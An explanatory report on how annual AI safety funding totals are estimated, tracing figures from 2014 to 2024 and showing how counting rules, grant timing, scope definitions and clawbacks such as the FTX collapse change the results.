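# How much money goes to AI safety each year: estimates from 2014 to 2026 and projections to 2030

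## What an annual total of AI safety money measures

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Some researchers study alignment, the problem of building systems that pursue the goals their developers intend. Others test new models for dangerous abilities, and people in policy institutes work on rules for the companies that build them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of human control over a system) and wider effects on society, such as disruption of the labour market. Philanthropists fund the work through grants, mostly to nonprofit organisations and universities. Governments run their own institutes and fund outside researchers; *A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists public funders in Britain, Canada, Australia, the United States and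 the European Union. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, employ their own safety teams. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* also counts about $268 million that investors have put into safety start-ups, but unlike grantmakers, these investors expect a return.

An annual total is an estimate of what these payers provided in one year. Nobody keeps accounts for the whole field, so analysts assemble the figure from separate records. The result depends a good deal on where they count, how they date a sum that covers several years, and what they accept as AI safety.

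### The path of a dollar

Money from a philanthropist usually changes hands several times before it pays anyone's salary. The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its staff investigate and approve grants, but according to its *Grantmaking Process*, it generally recommends each grant to an affiliate or partner, such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation or the Good Ventures Foundation, which carries out legal checks and then pays. More than 99.5 percent of the grants that staff conditionally approve are eventually funded. In 2024 the median wait between approval and payment was 22 days for a US nonprofit and 76 days for a university abroad, so a grant approved in December can easily be paid the following year.

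The recipient may be a research organisation, which spends the money on staff, computing power and offices, or a regranter, which is a second fund or a person with a budget that passes the donor's money on and chooses the final recipients. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, is partly a regranter, because larger funders have supplied some of its budget. A dollar that passes through a regranter goes from donor to fund to regranter to research organisation, and an analyst could count it at any of those points. Government money typically goes from a legislature through a department to an institute or a research council, and sometimes on to a university. A frontier lab pays its safety staff directly.

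A funder-side count adds up what donors and agencies say they gave. This is fairly quick because a few large funders account for most of the philanthropic money, but it misses donors who publish nothing. A recipient-side count adds up the budgets or spending of the organisations that do the work. It can include money from any source, but it requires tracking down many organisations, some of them very small, as well as individual researchers who publish no accounts. For example, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, an announcement by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives a recipient-side analyst a single figure. A funder-side analyst has to find each contribution separately and will undercount if any of those funders has no public list of grants.

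Funder-side counts also risk double counting, usually by including the same dollar once at the original donor and again at the regranter. Foreign aid statistics have the same problem, since rich countries give both directly and through bodies like the World Bank. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which compiles those statistics, has a fixed rule for this. Its *Glossary of statistical terms and concepts of development finance* states that tables of what a country receives show the money these bodies send it and leave out what donors paid into them. AI safety has no body that could impose such a rule, so each analyst has to choose one.

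### Promised, paid and spent

A commitment is money that a funder has promised, often for several years, and it is counted when promised. A disbursement is money that the funder pays out in a given year. When one country promises aid to another, the OECD records the commitment in full, "irrespective of the time required for the completion of disbursements". Multi-year commitments are common in AI safety too. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* mentions $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for the research lab Redwood Research.

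A hypothetical grant shows how much an annual total depends on the counting rule. On 1 July 2025, a fund promises $30 million over three years, paid in instalments of $10 million in July 2025, 2026 and 2027. Of each instalment, $8 million goes to a research organisation and $2 million to a regranter. By the end of December 2025, the research organisation is still hiring and has spent only $3 million. The regranter has promised and paid $1.5 million to individual researchers, who have spent a total of $0.5 million.

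| Rule | Total for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Commitments of the fund | $30 million |
| Commitments of the fund and of the regranter, added together | $31.5 million |
| The fund's commitment, spread evenly over its 36 months | $5 million |
| Disbursements of the fund | $10 million |
| Disbursements of the fund and of the regranter, added together | $11.5 million |
| Money that reached the research organisation and the individuals | $9.5 million |
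| Money that the research organisation and the individuals spent | $3.5 million |

The totals of $31.5 million and $11.5 million are wrong because each counts the same $1.5 million twice. The other five are all defensible, though the largest is more than eight times the smallest. If the recipients spend everything by the middle of 2028 and the regranter keeps nothing for its own costs, all five rules eventually count $30 million and differ only in which year they assign it to. In practice, a little of the money may also be returned. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* requires an organisation with a grant for a specific purpose to return whatever it has neither spent nor contracted to spend by the end date, unless it obtains an extension.

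The timing would matter much less if the field stayed the same size. A fund that made one such grant every year would, from the third year on, both promise and pay out $30 million a year. When funding grows, payments lag behind commitments. Suppose a fund's new three-year grants double in total each year, and each is paid in equal thirds starting in the year it is promised. Payments in a given year are then (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3, or about 58 percent, of that year's commitments. Coefficient Giving more than doubled its commitments to AI safety between 2024 and 2025, so the real figures probably contain a gap of this kind, though its size depends on how long the grants run and when the instalments are due.

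Formal accounts do not settle how much of a grant to count in a given year, because the accounting treatment depends on the wording of the contract. *Why the Distinction Matters*, a guide from the US accounting firm PKF O'Connor Davies, explains the American standard. A foundation books an unconditional grant as an expense in full in the year it makes the promise, with instalments due more than a year ahead entered at their present value. If later instalments depend on a measurable target, and the foundation may withhold them if the recipient misses it, the foundation books them only as the recipient meets the target. The invented grant would therefore appear in the fund's 2025 accounts at a little under $30 million, or at $10 million if the second and third instalments depended on a hiring target.

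Every sum so far has been a flow, an amount per year. A donor's fortune or a foundation's endowment is a stock, an amount that exists at one moment, and including it in an annual total requires an assumption about how fast the owner will give it away. The share given away in a year is the payout rate. US law sets a minimum for most grantmaking foundations, which must distribute roughly 5 percent of the value of their investment assets by the end of the following tax year, according to *Private foundations study terms and concepts* from the IRS, the US tax agency. An endowment of $1 billion thus implies at least about $50 million a year, spread over all the causes the foundation supports and including some of its running costs. No such minimum applies to a billionaire's personal wealth, or to a public pledge to give it away.

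### Which work counts

In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), Harding and Kirk-Giannini found no consensus on what belongs to the field. The simplest definition covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They argue that in practice many researchers and organisations reserve the term for work on catastrophic risks from future systems and treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal.

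A funding total can have roughly three scopes. The narrowest includes only research on catastrophic risk. The middle scope adds policy work and fieldbuilding, meaning programmes that recruit and train people for the field. The widest includes all work on making AI reliable and fair. If the regranter in the invented example gives its entire $6 million to policy fellowships, only $24 million of the fund's $30 million commitment counts under the narrowest scope. Under the widest, the $6 million still counts, and the total rises because it includes other funders, mainly the public agencies that finance university computer science. Real funders may not use any of these scopes. Coefficient Giving, for example, reports yearly totals for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding combined.

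Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) gives some idea of how much the widest scope includes. They searched two academic databases for AI papers with words such as "safe", "robust" or "align", followed citations from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 of nearly 2,800 results. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, for example classifiers that lose accuracy when their input data contain errors. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, which includes whether an AI agent would let people correct it. These proportions probably overstate the share of conventional engineering, because the search ended in November 2023 and found few papers outside peer-reviewed outlets, and much of the work on catastrophic risk first appears outside those outlets. Even so, a total on the widest scope would include a lot of money from people who have never thought of themselves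 as working on catastrophic risk.

The definition of AI safety can also change from one year to the next. The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio et al.) covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves out bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. A funding total based on the report's definition would have fallen between the two editions even if every funder had given the same amount.

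Once the scope is fixed, sorting the grants still takes judgement. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* covers 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder backed mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recommended for funding in 2025. It assigns each organisation to one or two causes, based on a brief look at its website. Another analyst might well have classified some of them differently.

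### Where the figures come from

Annual totals for philanthropy are built mainly from itemised grants, each published with a named recipient, an amount and a date. Each of Coefficient Giving's funds has a public database with the "vast majority" of its grants, according to *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. Entries typically appear within a few months. Some entries combine similar grants, and staff occasionally withhold a grant if publishing it could endanger the recipient or undermine the work. Regranters may also publish lists. *EA Funds has a public grants database* describes one that gives the fund, project, grantee and payout. The *EA Grants Database* gathers data from several such funders on one site.

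US charity tax returns provide a second record. A private foundation, usually funded by one family or company, files Form 990-PF and must list its grants by recipient. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990-PF* require the total in two columns. One covers grants "paid (or accrued)" under the foundation's own accounting method, and the other covers only cash paid during the year, so the invented $30 million grant could appear on a single line as both nearly $30 million and $10 million. Most US research nonprofits instead file Form 990, which gives their revenue and spending and so suits a recipient-side count. Community foundations also file Form 990, but they list recipients without identifying the donor whose account supplied the money, so the return alone doesn't show which of the Silicon Valley Community Foundation's grants began as recommendations from Coefficient Giving. Tax returns often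 become available a year or more after the spending.

Government funding appears in budget documents, public institutes' annual reports and announcements of research awards. These follow financial years, which run from April to March in Britain and from October to September for the US federal government, and ministers often announce one figure for a programme of several years. Analysts have to divide these figures between calendar years to get an annual total.

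Records of safety spending are thinnest for frontier labs. Company filings report research and computing costs, but a lab has little reason to list safety separately. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's filing, which describes the company's computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that serves research, model development, customers and internal use. Analysts have mostly had to estimate safety budgets from the number of staff on safety teams and the cost per person.

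## The first totals, 2014 to 2020

The earliest totals that people still quote come from *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, which the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) published in February 2017. CEA is a charity that supports effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The study put spending on AI safety at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and forecast $10.5 million for 2017.

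### The 2017 study

This count added up money by recipient rather than by funder. It included only organisations explicitly working to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, meaning the risk that AI systems far more capable than people cause human extinction or some equally permanent disaster. The author identified projects that described themselves as AI safety and others that people in the field pointed out. If an organisation also did unrelated work, the author estimated the relevant share from its mix of projects. The count covers strategy and outreach as well as technical research. It leaves out near-term AI policy and mainstream computer science on subjects such as verification, the latter because its relevance and budgets were hard to assess. As far as possible, the author dated money by when the work took place, so the totals are closer to spending than to commitments.

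CEA also published a breakdown by type of work, in millions of dollars:

| Type of work | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research in universities | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical research in companies | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical research in nonprofits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
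| Outreach | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 1.10 |
| Rationality training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | to be determined |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |

In 2014 almost all AI safety work took place at two organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit with a mathematical research programme, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which mostly studied long-run strategy. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had an explicit AI safety programme, but most of these were tiny. MIRI was still the largest research group, with seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75 million, as much as the whole field had spent two years earlier. Excluding MIRI and the companies, the 2016 total was about $3.2 million, an average of roughly $70,000 for each remaining organisation.

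The company figures are the weakest. They are based on what some researchers inside and outside the companies said about how much time people there spent on safety, and on an assumed cost of $300,000 a year for each full-time researcher, including overheads and computing. At that rate, the $1.6 million for 2016 would pay for a little over five researchers for the whole year. The study estimated that there were three or four at Google DeepMind at the end of 2016, and probably between half a researcher and one and a half at OpenAI and Google Brain, then another of Google's AI research groups. Those headcounts fit the total, but most of DeepMind's researchers had only just arrived, so the $1.6 million looks more like a full year's cost for the staff in place in December than what the companies spent during 2016.

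Higher pay also inflated the growth. Several researchers moved from nonprofits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI during this period. The author estimated that a researcher who left a nonprofit with little funding for OpenAI would add about ten times as much to the totals, even if their research stayed the same.

Most of the university money came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit to which Elon Musk had given $10 million for regranting to researchers, according to Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. FLI awarded its first grants in 2015, so a count of commitments would have put them in that year, when the study's total was a third of Musk's gift. Because universities usually take several months to release a grant, the author instead assumed that FLI's grantees spent nothing in 2015, 37 percent of their money in 2016, 31 percent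 in 2017 and the rest later. The author based this schedule on aggregate data and accepted that it would be wrong for individual grants.

Musk's money could also have entered the total twice. He and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) funded a strategy research centre at FHI through FLI. The author listed the centre once, under FHI, but warned that with so much regranting some double counting might remain. One smaller inconsistency is that strategy budgets grew by about 20 percent in 2016 according to the commentary, but by 61 percent according to the table.

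The study's headline forecast for 2017 was $10.5 million, but later writers usually give about $9 million. Their figure comes from the study's table, which totals $9.09 million and has no 2017 figure for rationality training. The main provider of that training, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), had not yet published its financial estimates for the year. For a chart of how spending was distributed, the author assumed that CFAR would spend $1 million, which brings the total to about $10.1 million. The study does not explain the remaining $0.4 million of the forecast.

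The $9 million figure is better for comparison with earlier years. The table includes nothing for rationality training in 2015, when CFAR spent $920,000, and only $40,000 in 2016. Adding $1 million for CFAR in 2017 therefore widens the scope and makes growth look faster. The field grows by 60 percent from 2016 under the higher forecast and by 39 percent under the lower one. The author, writing in February 2017, called the forecast a "very loose guess". It relies on rough assumptions about how quickly new university centres could hire, and it leaves out FLI's next round of grants and a centre that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was planning.

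### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

A grant to OpenAI made the forecast out of date within weeks. Open Philanthropy had made AI safety a focus area in 2016, according to *Timeline of AI safety*. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky called this a larger "bet" than the organisation was placing on its other causes that year, though not necessarily in money. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. Good Ventures' published record of the grant, *OpenAI — General Support*, lists the full $30 million under a single date.

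A later dataset puts Open Philanthropy's 2017 giving to technical safety at $43.2 million, most of it the OpenAI grant. That is four times CEA's higher forecast for the entire field, even though the forecast also covered strategy, ethics and outreach.

OpenAI was a nonprofit at the time, but most of its work went into making AI systems more capable. It had approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support, which OpenAI could spend on any of its work, together with a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director. He and one other board member would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. It argued that if AI changed the world sooner than expected, OpenAI would probably have far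 more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. So the size of the grant reflects what Open Philanthropy would pay for a close relationship with a leading developer, which may have little to do with the cost of safety research.

There are at least three ways to enter it in the accounts for 2017:

| Treatment of the $30 million | Open Philanthropy's technical safety giving in 2017 |
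|---|---|
| Booked at once | $43.2 million |
| Spread over three years, at $10 million a year | $23.2 million |
| Left out, as money for an AI company | $13.2 million |

The first treatment gives the largest total for 2017 and then a sharp fall in 2018, when OpenAI was still receiving $10 million a year. The second removes the spike but still counts everything OpenAI did with the money as safety work. At CEA's assumed cost of $300,000 per researcher, $10 million a year would pay for 33 safety researchers. A few months earlier, CEA had estimated that OpenAI had one and a half at most, who would cost less than $0.5 million a year. OpenAI may well have hired more during the grant, but it would have had to hire many more for most of the money to go to safety. The $10 million a year belongs in an estimate of what Open Philanthropy gave in the hope of reducing AI risk, but for a series that continues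 the 2017 study, leaving the grant out is much more accurate.

Even without OpenAI, the $13.2 million from one funder is more than CEA forecast for all funders. But the $13.2 million includes money promised for later years, so the gap doesn't show that the forecast was badly wrong. For example, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* describes a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years, awarded in October 2017. Spreading that grant as well, at $1.25 million a year, lowers the total to $10.7 million if the dataset counted it in full. Recipients would also have needed time to spend what they received.

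### Estimates for 2019 and 2020

The next total is about $40 million for 2019. It comes from *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), a post by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The post estimates that risks from AI received about 10 percent of the effective altruism movement's $416 million. The author made the estimates in early 2020 and published them, with a few adjustments, in August 2021.

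This estimate counted what funders gave, and most of it came from Open Philanthropy's grants database. Because the grants were uneven and often lasted three years or more, the author averaged them over 2017 to 2019. The author guessed that all other donors gave a combined $30 million a year to AI, other causes concerned with the long-term future, and the effective altruism movement itself. This guess started from a rough tally of known medium-sized donors, and the author divided it between causes by impression. The estimate excludes donors who did not give as part of effective altruism, as well as company safety teams, which the 2017 study included. The author asked readers to treat the figures as "extremely rough" and had not checked them with the people involved.

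Averaging worked well for the OpenAI grant, since it assigns $10 million to each of the three years, but it works less well for a second very large grant. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy think tank. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists the full amount under that month, with "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" as the focus area. That entry alone is larger than 80,000 Hours' total for the year. Over its five-year term the grant comes to $11 million a year, but a three-year average ending in 2019 assigns about $18 million to each year.

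If 80,000 Hours put both grants into its average in full, they supplied about $28 million of the $40 million, and everything else came to roughly $12 million. Holding that $12 million fixed, the total for 2019 depends on the two large grants as follows:

| Treatment of the OpenAI and CSET grants | Total for 2019 |
|---|---|
| Each booked in the year of the award | $67 million |
| Both averaged over 2017 to 2019 | $40 million |
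| Each spread over its own term | $33 million |
| OpenAI left out, CSET spread over five years | $23 million |
| Both left out | $12 million |

There is less reason to leave out CSET than OpenAI. CSET set out to advise the US government on emerging technologies and security, beginning with AI. Open Philanthropy thought that national security officials often focused too much on technological superiority, and that this could make accidents and arms races more likely. It wanted policymakers to have better advice before demands for regulation grew. These aims fit a scope that includes policy work. The 2017 study's rules would probably have excluded much of CSET's funding, though, because they left out near-term policy and counted only the relevant share of a mixed organisation.

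Open Philanthropy said the grant to CSET was large partly because a new centre needs a long commitment. If annual totals count grants in the year they were awarded, that commitment appears as one exceptional year, followed by nothing for CSET until its next award. About three years after CSET's launch, Open Philanthropy gave it another $42 million, which took its total funding above $100 million and would appear as a second jump.

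Open Philanthropy also said that, even with the CSET grant, it gave less per year to AI than to scientific research. 80,000 Hours instead lists more for AI ($40 million) than for scientific research ($22 million). The two may have categorized some grants differently, or Open Philanthropy may have spread the CSET grant over five years.

80,000 Hours' post also gives a larger figure for AI, $83 million, which estimates total resources by combining funding with the value of people's labour. From a survey of people in effective altruism, the author estimated that about 430 highly engaged members were working on AI, valued their labour at $100,000 each, and added the resulting $43 million to the $40 million of funding. Using the $83 million as a funding total would count many salaries twice, because grants paid some of those people.

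Two estimates exist for 2020. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put spending on reducing risk from AI at between $10 million and $50 million, a range that includes four of the five totals in the table above. In a 2022 profile of AI risk for 80,000 Hours, Hilton gave a figure of around $50 million for spending on "reducing the worst risks from AI". His summary of the profile does not divide the $50 million by funder or recipient, and one of his footnotes implies a total of only about $10 million. He writes there that even $1 billion a year spent on making AI more capable would be around 100 times the spending on reducing the risks. With $50 million, the ratio would be 20.

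Hilton also estimated that about 300 people were working directly on the problem. Spending of $50 million would come to about $167,000 per person, which is plausible for a field of researchers and policy staff. But his 90 percent confidence interval for the headcount ran from about 100 to about 1,500 people, which would put the cost per person anywhere from about $33,000 to $500,000. The headcount is therefore consistent with many totals besides $50 million.

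Later writers combined these figures into a single trend. Giving What We Can's donor guide, *Beneficial artificial intelligence*, lists under $2 million for 2014, nearly $10 million for 2017 and roughly $40 million for 2019. The first figure is an estimate of what organisations spent, and the second is a forecast of it. The third is an average of what donors promised from 2017 to 2019, excluding company spending, so it describes 2017 and 2018 about as well as 2019. The field did grow a great deal after 2014, when two organisations made up nearly all of it, but the apparent fourfold rise between 2017 and 2019 comes partly from the change of method. These figures cannot show how much of that rise was real.

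By 2020, people who followed the subject believed that AI safety received tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly from one donor. They had better evidence for that donor's large share than for the total. If 80,000 Hours counted the OpenAI and CSET grants in full, those two Open Philanthropy grants alone accounted for about 70 percent of its $40 million average.

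## Totals built from grant databases, 2021 to 2024

By the early 2020s, the main philanthropic funders had published enough itemised grants for an outsider to add them up. Stephen McAleese did so in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023), a guide for people looking for grants. He revised it in January 2024 and again in January 2025, when he estimated AI safety funding for 2024 at $111.2 million.

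### How McAleese counts

McAleese counts the money from the funders' side, starting with the grant databases of Open Philanthropy and a few other large funds. He picks out the AI safety grants and totals them by year with a short program. A grant counts in full in the year it was awarded, even if it runs for five years. For funders without a usable database, he adds an estimate, usually based on what they have announced.

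He defines AI safety as research "focused on reducing risks from advanced AI (AGI) such as existential risks". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system about as capable as people at most tasks. He excludes work on jobs, fairness, privacy, ethics and disinformation, which he considers less important in the long term and less neglected. His examples include grants to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy institute, and to MATS, which trains new researchers, so his totals cover policy and fieldbuilding as well as research, which is roughly the middle scope.

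In 2023 a reader recalculated the guide's moving average from yearly totals of $63.8 million for 2019, $19.6 million for 2020, $90.8 million for 2021 and $118.7 million for 2022. The 2019 total is about $24 million higher than 80,000 Hours' estimate, probably because McAleese counts Open Philanthropy's five-year grant to CSET entirely in 2019, which would also explain most of the fall in 2020.

### The FTX Future Fund

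The FTX Future Fund, a large new funder, launched in February 2022 and was gone within ten months. Most of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. At launch, it planned to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion, according to Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M*. AI safety was one of several causes it supported. It also invited 21 part-time regranters to distribute money over about six months. FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* gives their typical budgets as $250,000 to a few million dollars each.

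McAleese estimates that the fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. The grants included $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit building a research assistant called Elicit, and $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell University. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and the fund closed. Recipients had to return many donations made after 11 August, because US bankruptcy law makes payments from roughly the three months before a filing the easiest to recover. McAleese therefore counts nothing after 1 August. He warns that $32 million could still be too high, since the fund may never have paid some of the earlier grants.

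A forced return of this kind is called a clawback, and the right way to count it is not obvious. Suppose a fund promises a research group $1 million in September 2022 and pays $600,000 before going bankrupt in November. By then the group has spent $250,000. In 2024 the group returns the full $600,000, and a second donor gives it $250,000 to replace what it had spent.

| Counting rule | 2022 | 2024 | Both years |
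|---|---|---|---|
| Original promises, never revised | $1,000,000 | $250,000 | $1,250,000 |
| Payments minus refunds | $600,000 | −$350,000 | $250,000 |
| McAleese's rule, with late grants left out | $0 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Money spent on research | $250,000 | $0 | $250,000 |

Only the first rule gives the wrong sum, which is off by a factor of five. Subtracting refunds in the year they happen gives the right sum but understates 2024 funding for the rest of the field. McAleese's rule also gives the right sum, but two years late. The most accurate method is to reduce the 2022 entry to the $250,000 that paid for research and leave out the second donor's replacement grant. This requires information from recipients. The Future Fund's database doesn't have this information, because it went offline after the collapse and the surviving copies show the grants as originally awarded.

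Other funders soon had less to give as well. Bergal (2023, *April 2023*) reports that the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) raised its standard for grants at the end of 2022 because less money was available for projects concerned with the long-term future. FTX was presumably a large part of the reason. The new standard would have ruled out 28 percent of the grants LTFF made earlier in 2022. Applications rose from an average of 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in early 2023.

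### The total for 2024

McAleese's figures for 2024 are as follows, in millions of dollars. The last column describes how firm each figure is.

| Funder or programme | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 63.6 | Grant database |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 13.2 | Published grants, AI safety share of $19.86 million |
| US National Science Foundation, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | 10.0 | Announced budget |
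| OpenAI, Superalignment Fast Grants | 9.9 | Grants from a $10 million programme |
| Future of Life Institute | 5.0 | Guess from the programmes it announced |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 4.0 | Published grants, AI safety share of $5.4 million |
| AI Safety Fund | 3.0 | Apparently a guess |
| Manifund | 1.5 | Probably the platform's public records |
| Other | 1.0 | Guess |
| Total | 111.2 | |

Open Philanthropy supplied 57 percent of the total. The three guesses add up to only $9 million, so large errors in them would not change the total much. A bigger uncertainty is how McAleese decided which grants were for AI safety.

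The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises rounds in which invited advisers, called recommenders, assess applications for a donor, usually Jaan Tallinn. It has no large endowment of its own. Each recommender estimates how much good every additional dollar would do at each organisation, and Tallinn similarly rates how much money he would trust each recommender to allocate. Software combines these judgements into proposed grants, the participants discuss and revise them, and Tallinn can adjust the final amounts. According to McAleese, SFF gave about $53 million to AI safety from 2019 to the end of 2023. Its median AI safety grant was $100,000, compared with $257,000 at Open Philanthropy.

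The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) covers a round with twelve recommenders and $19.86 million, all from Tallinn. McAleese counted two thirds of this as AI safety. Only about $1 million of the round went to organisations with no obvious connection to AI, such as biosecurity groups, a charity that plans for food shortages after disasters and an institute that promotes new cities with their own laws. He must also have left out around $5 million that went to borderline cases. Some of these were probably university groups that study fairness, since $2.26 million of the round was specifically for that subject. An analyst with a slightly broader definition could easily have counted $17 million or $18 million.

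McAleese's total seems to leave out a second 2024 round from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The round funded the design of mechanisms built into AI chips that could enforce limits on how people use the chips. SFF's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* puts the round at $4.1 million, of which Tallinn provided $2.7 million. McAleese gives SFF's total for all grants as $19.86 million, which is the size of the main round alone.

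LTFF makes much smaller grants than SFF, with a median of $25,000 for AI safety. They typically pay for training, a career change or independent research. The fund began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. In 2022 about half its money came from direct donations and about 40 percent from Open Philanthropy. It expected to spend $8.4 million across all its causes in 2024 but spent only $5.4 million. For 2023, McAleese assumed that about two thirds of its grants were for AI safety. In *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations*, which covers the previous eleven months, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues mention 13 grantees who asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants, worth $529,819 in total.

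The National Science Foundation (NSF) programme fits McAleese's definition least well. In June 2024 NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Several concern self-driving cars, robots or power grids, and only two explicitly deal with generative AI. One of those, at Harvard, aims to develop mathematical guarantees that generative AI will not stray from its intended behaviour. Most of the rest is reliability engineering of a kind that long predates concern about AGI. Some of it may be useful for more advanced systems, but a strict reading of the definition would exclude most of the $10 million.

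OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* fit much better in McAleese's table. The table leaves out the cost of companies' own safety teams, but this money went to outside researchers. OpenAI launched the programme in December 2023 with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. It offered between $100,000 and $2 million to university labs, nonprofits and individuals for research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people.

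The AI Safety Fund also gets much of its money from companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in late 2023 with several philanthropists, and it had a little over $10 million in total. It opened its first round of grants in April 2024. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, a second group of recipients, announced in December 2025, got more than $5 million. That leaves at most about $5 million for the first group and any later projects, so $3 million is a reasonable guess for 2024.

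Open Philanthropy, SFF and LTFF together gave about as much to AI safety in 2024 as in 2023. By McAleese's figures, Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million in 2023, SFF about $30 million and LTFF about $4.3 million, or roughly $80 million in total. In 2024 they gave $80.8 million, because Open Philanthropy's increase almost exactly offset SFF's decline. If total funding grew at all, the growth came from newer sources, mainly NSF and the AI companies.

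### A forecast of $189 million

Before the 2024 data were available, a reader of McAleese's guide used it and a few other sources to forecast that AI safety would receive $189 million that year. The reader first calculated $169 million, but another commenter corrected the addition. This table compares the forecast with McAleese's later count, in millions of dollars.

| Source of money | Forecast | McAleese's count | Difference |
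|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 80 | 63.6 | −16.4 |
| Safety work inside AI companies | 30 | not counted | −30.0 |
| Future of Life Institute | 30 | 5.0 | −25.0 |
| UK Foundation Model Taskforce | 20 | not counted | −20.0 |
| Jaan Tallinn, mostly through SFF | 20 | 13.2 | −6.8 |
| NSF | 5 | 10.0 | +5.0 |
| LTFF | 2 | 4.0 | +2.0 |
| Nonlinear Fund, Giving What We Can members and other small donors | 2 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
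| Superalignment Fast Grants | not included | 9.9 | +9.9 |
| AI Safety Fund | not included | 3.0 | +3.0 |
| Manifund | not included | 1.5 | +1.5 |
| Total | 189 | 111.2 | −77.8 |

Nearly two thirds of the $77.8 million gap arises because the reader included $30 million for companies and $20 million for a new British government body, which McAleese's 2024 table leaves out. The company figure is close to McAleese's estimate of $32 million a year. For the British body, the reader guessed how many years its initial £100 million would last.

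Without those two rows, the forecast is $139 million and the gap shrinks to $27.8 million. The remaining errors mostly cancel out, except for the Future of Life Institute (FLI). In 2021 the programmer Vitalik Buterin gave FLI cryptocurrency with a nominal value of about $665 million. The reader rounded this to $600 million, assumed FLI could turn half of it into cash, and spread the resulting $300 million over ten years, or $30 million a year. Another commenter on the guide doubted that FLI would spend anything close to that in 2024.

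The accounts of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) support the doubt. Its financial statement for 2023 records $372.7 million in grants to charitable organisations in 2022, which left it with net assets of only $11.6 million at the end of that year, so it could not have been holding $300 million in reserve for grants in 2024. *2024 FLI Audited Financials* records grants of $9.2 million in 2023 and $7.3 million in 2024. McAleese's guess of $5 million was therefore much closer, though possibly a little low. Some of the $7.3 million went to other causes, including a project on political leadership run by The Elders, a group of senior public figures. McAleese had to guess because FLI's *2024 Grants* lists recipients without amounts.

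Using accounts in place of grant databases can overstate a year's funding. The $372.7 million was probably FLI moving most of its endowment to other bodies, which could then spend it over many years. Counting the transfer as AI safety funding for 2022 would roughly quadruple that year's total, even though very little of the money could have reached researchers by December.

### Why universities are not in the table

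Academic research was the hardest part for McAleese to estimate. Universities do much work on topics close to AI safety, such as making models more transparent or robust. Gavin Leech had argued that this work matters even if only a small fraction of it is relevant to AGI. By his rough estimate, universities contributed about as much as the whole effective altruism movement.

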